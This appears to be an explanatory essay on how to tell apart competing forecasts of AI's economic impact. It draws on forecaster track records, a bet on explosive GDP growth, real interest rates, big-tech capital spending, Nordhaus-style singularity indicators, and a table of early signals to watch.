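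Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's results on that test came early, but they don't favour either side much, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that a high score doesn't make a job easy to automate. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so a widely shared video of such a failure would tell us little about which side is right.

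Both sides expect early 2029 to look much like the present, with people still doing most of the work, though *AI 2027* only barely agrees. Its median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper, were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both sides expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, and this already looks doubtful. People can still argue about "independently", because a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof. But if the expectation fails, both sides will have been wrong.

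Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They think such a system could emerge only through long use in the real world, so a sudden advance inside one company, before wide deployment, would count heavily against them. The two groups said they were working together on measures that would show earlier which future is coming.

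### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 five people bet on this question, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho will pay Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill $240,000 if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, those three will pay Moll and Ho $60,000. Imas, Moll's co-author, is not part of the bet.

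A recovery from a recession doesn't count, because the parties measure growth from the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier. If GDP per person fell from $70,000 to $60,000 and climbed back within a year, it would have grown by almost 17%, but the fast-growth side would win only if it reached $80,500. The parties also count only humans as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

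The odds are 4 to 1. If *p* is the chance of such growth, the fast-growth side breaks even when

*p* × 240,000 = (1 − *p*) × 60,000

which gives a *p* of 20%. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll that it is lower, but the bet doesn't show by how much. Moll might believe 1% or 19%.

Even the 20% break-even chance is approximate, because the fast-growth side collects only in a world where people are much richer and an extra dollar matters less. If a dollar in that world were worth half as much to the bettors as a dollar now, the break-even chance would rise to 33%, and Moll could put the chance of fast growth at 30% and still sensibly bet against it. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, most likely for work on AI risks, so his reasoning may differ from that of someone who wants the money. The parties have put nothing in escrow and are relying on one another's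 reputations, and nobody will collect if AI causes a catastrophe.

The bet's threshold is very high. Even in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to early 2030. If the population grew by 0.5%, GDP per person would rise by about 14.8%, just short of what MacAskill's side would need to win that year. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine.

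### Marking a scenario against events

A bet that ends in 2033 is little help before then, but *AI 2027* made predictions for every few months. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities it predicted had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
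| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company in June | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicts fully automated programming at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, they would take 32 and 51 months, and so arrive in late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project's own model gives mid-2028 and mid-2030 because the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

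The 65% figure is less exact than it looks. It averages the scores for categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because nearly half of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The pace of METR's 80% time horizon is 1.04 times the prediction in the group's model, but 0.66 times the prediction in the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The SWE-bench result is also doubtful, because OpenAI later found that many of the test's hardest problems rejected correct answers.

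The forecasters also graded their own work. They gave themselves a low score for how much AI was speeding up research, but one of them explains in a reply at Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much AI was helping in the first place. Many of the qualitative predictions came true, but some were easy. For example, the scenario described training methods that companies were already using.

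Its figures for the end of 2026 are harder to reach, mainly because of the 80% time horizon. On the group's central path, the horizon should reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos in the spring. Reaching 120 hours requires a little over five doublings, which at four months each would take until about the start of 2028. For the scenario to stay on schedule, the horizon would have to grow much faster than its recent trend. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which predicted $55 billion a year for the leading company, while OpenAI's revenue is reported to be about $70 billion. The scenario also predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast, and Anthropic said in August that the gain was significant but less than twofold, which is not far off.

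Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the original project, reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates for automated programming moved later during 2025 and earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives slightly earlier dates still. Forecasters should revise in both directions when evidence is mixed, but this makes any one date a poor summary of what they think.

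### Forecasters and economists

Larger panels are more cautious. If AGI arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects it in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) in 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress on benchmarks. In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. The same people underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overshooting. It also points out that some people expect human-level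 AI late because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, not because they expect low scores. Surprisingly high scores would give these people no reason to expect it sooner.

Polls often don't ask economists to commit to a number. In late 2025, for example, the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked leading economists whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. *AI and Growth* gives the results, weighted by each economist's confidence.

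| Answer | American panel | European panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Few economists in the poll disagree, but the question doesn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard agreed because he thought it more likely than not that productivity growth would rise by at least half a percentage point. Someone who expects 30% growth would also agree. The poll shows that most economists don't dismiss AI, but not whether they expect its effect to be more like that of the internet or the Industrial Revolution.

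### What interest rates should do

Pete Klenow, one of the American economists, told the Kent Clark Center that stock prices seemed to support his answer. Share prices are hard to interpret, though. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that a government might take over the profits, that the winning company might not be listed on the stock market, and that shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. They prefer to use real (after-inflation) interest rates.

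People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. The same happens if people expect AI to kill them, since savings would then be no use. In its simplest form, the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*ψ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *ρ* measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later. A risk of extinction raises *ρ*. The last term, *ψ*, measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change.

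In an example from Chow and colleagues, *ρ* is 1% and *ψ* is 1, so growth of 1% goes with a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% with a real rate of 31%. Their evidence points to a weaker effect. Across countries, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with an average rise of about 0.53 percentage points in real rates.

| Expected growth | Real rate in the simple example | Real rate with the weaker effect |
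| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 6% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 11% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 31% | 16.9% |

Rates like those at the bottom of the table would be easy to notice. But the table assumes that investors are certain, and doubt changes the rates a lot. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth for five years, followed by five more years at either 2% or 30%. With the values from the simple example, the ten-year real rate is 3.0% if nobody expects the boom and 16.3% if everybody is sure of it. If investors give the boom a 20% chance, the rate is only 4.6%. A bond pays the same amount in both futures, but the money is worth more to people in the future where they are poorer, so the ordinary future has more influence on the bond's price.

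Real interest rates are far below what a confident forecast of explosive growth would imply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a rate of 2.7% for 30-year inflation-protected American bonds in May 2026, which in the simple example corresponds to growth of 1.7% a year for three decades. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026). According to *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), low rates could mean either that transformative AI is probably decades away or that investors are badly underestimating it.

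### Why low rates may mean little

A third possibility is that investors expect transformative AI and interest rates stay low anyway. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The model drops the assumption that everyone is alike. When people differ, the gains can go mainly to shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds expect to have less and save more.

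Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what people can buy as well as how much. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years, they might save for them instead of borrowing. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates.

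The reaction of bond markets to new models is also the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Treasury yields fell around these dates, and the fall lasted about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

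Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that an average AI release lowered investors' expectations of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious response to good news about AI. They also consider explanations in which growth expectations rise, including extra saving by the wealthy and a lower risk that the American government will have trouble paying its debts. They can't tell which explanation is right, but conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously.

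If expected transformation can push yields either up or down, low yields are weak evidence against it. A very large rise would still be informative, because few things other than explosive growth or fear of extinction would push long-term real interest rates to 10% in a country that lenders expected to repay its debts.

### What a trillion dollars of equipment implies

Companies' investments also show what their managers expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had capital spending of $155 billion in 2022 and plan about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has published a figure for that year. They ask how much more productive the AI sector would have to become to justify the spending.

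They treat the 2022 figure as the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it (155/0.25). Now suppose productivity jumps to *m* times its old level, so that companies want *m* times as much equipment. They build the extra in the first year and replace a quarter of the new total in each of the next three. Total spending over the four years is then

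620 × (*m* − 0.75 + 0.75*m*)

Actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7. The result doesn't depend much on the guess for 2027, because *m* would still be 2.4 if spending that year stayed at the 2026 level.

The AI sector was about 3% of the economy at the start, so this jump would add only 5% to GDP by around 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2028 and 2029.

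| Further jumps | Chance | Addition to GDP | AI's share of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The chances in the table are not forecasts. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. The spending supports only the first jump, and it reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. In the late 1990s telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter accept that their estimate is too high if today's companies are making the same mistake. One of them works at the investment firm Point72, which may gain or lose from how investors see AI.

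Heavy spending is consistent with both a boom and a bubble, so earnings will be the better test. Even if spending does not jump again, the sector's equipment would have to earn about $680 billion a year, compared with $240 billion before spending surged. A shortfall would not prove that the technology was weak, however, since the internet eventually needed the fibre laid during the dot-com boom.

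Their model gives another reason to be careful with the interest-rate test. If investors are fairly cautious, the possibility of more jumps raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because the uncertainty makes people want safe assets. The same possibility raises the extra return investors demand on shares by up to three percentage points.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests that look for the changes a singularity would cause in the economy itself, rather than inferring beliefs from prices or spending. An economic singularity is a point after which improvements in computing make growth faster and faster. Nordhaus thought the main question was how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, companies will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets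 cheaper, and computing's rapid progress will spread to the whole economy.

If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should speed up. Income should shift from workers to the owners of capital, and within capital towards computers and software. Futurism reported that two of the seven indicators in Nordhaus's original paper pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near, and kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

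Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised set of 12 indicators every month. It compares each with a range of values that would be normal if the trends up to 2019 had levelled off in 2010. A value in the top 20% of that range is mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top 5% is strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 the results were:

- **Strong evidence:** capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in companies' long-lived assets.
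- **Mild evidence:** the ten-year real interest rate, electricity generation, and two further measures of the weight of computers and software.
- **Neutral:** growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use, and two measures of how far machines have replaced labour along supply chains.

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild level, when two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed. But both strong results continue long trends that began before the current kind of AI, and the lab's method deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence. Slow diffusion would also produce these results. Growth, which is supposed to become explosive if AI is transformative, is neutral on every measure.

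The supply-chain measures deserve more attention than they get. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting the parts, the materials and everything used to make them. The figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly. If it approached 100%, machines would be making more machines with almost no human labour, as theories of explosive growth require.

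Even good tests can be ambiguous. Nordhaus expected the amount of capital per unit of output to rise before a singularity. Stanford's researchers think this ratio would eventually fall as each machine produced more, and they did not use it as a test.

### Signs to watch

GDP will probably be one of the last measures to tell the views apart. Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 start from the same point and diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, how quickly it spreads and how much it raises productivity where people use it. But Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* also says that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals.

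The share of work AI does should therefore be a more useful early sign than growth. AI performed about 1.4% of American labour tasks in mid-2026, and in the scenarios it performs 4%, 12% or 30% by the start of 2030. If the share grew by the same percentage each year, it would be about 2.2%, 3.5% or 5.2% at the start of 2028. By then, surveys might distinguish the highest path from the lowest, but probably not from the middle one.

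No single measure separates all four views. AI success on whole freelance projects, or on the same task five times running, would count against the capability sceptics but would hardly distinguish the other three views. The amount of work AI does is a better test of slow diffusion. Separating rapid transformation from bounded growth requires evidence on GDP, supply chains and whether AI research keeps speeding up.

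Under each view, the table lists the entry for 2028 first and the entry for 2030 second. The task shares come from matching Anthropic's scenarios to the views, and the 4 to 5% growth is Moll and Imas's baseline. The other expectations are rough inferences from each view's reasoning, and the view's supporters have not committed to them.

| Measure, with latest value | Rapid transformation | Bounded growth | Slow diffusion | Capability-sceptical | What could mislead |
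| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American GDP growth (about 2%) | 4%; 10% or more | 3%; 4–5% | 2%; 2.5% | 2%; 2% | Data-centre construction, or recovery from a recession |
| Labour tasks that AI performs (1.4%) | 5%; 30% | 3.5%; 12% | 2%; 4% | 2%; 3% | Staff who use AI only because managers count it |
| Freelance projects a client would accept (16%) | 50%; 90% | 40%; 75% | 40%; 70% | 25%; 35% | Larger budgets, or training aimed at the test |
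| Tax tasks right on all five tries (29%) | 70%; 95% | 60%; 85% | 55%; 80% | 35%; 45% | Test questions that leak into training data |
| Speed of AI research compared with no AI (under 2 times at Anthropic) | 3 times; 10 times or more | 2 times; 3 times | 2 times; 2.5 times | 1.5 times; under 2 times | Counts of code, or staff's own estimates |
| 30-year real interest rate (2.7%) | 4%; 7%, if investors agree | 3%; 3.5% | 2.5–3%; 3% | 2.5–3%; 2.5–3% | Government borrowing, or saving out of fear |
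| Capital's share of each dollar spent on electronics (flat) | Rising; rising fast | Flat; rising slightly | Flat; flat | Flat; flat | High profits at chip makers without more automation |
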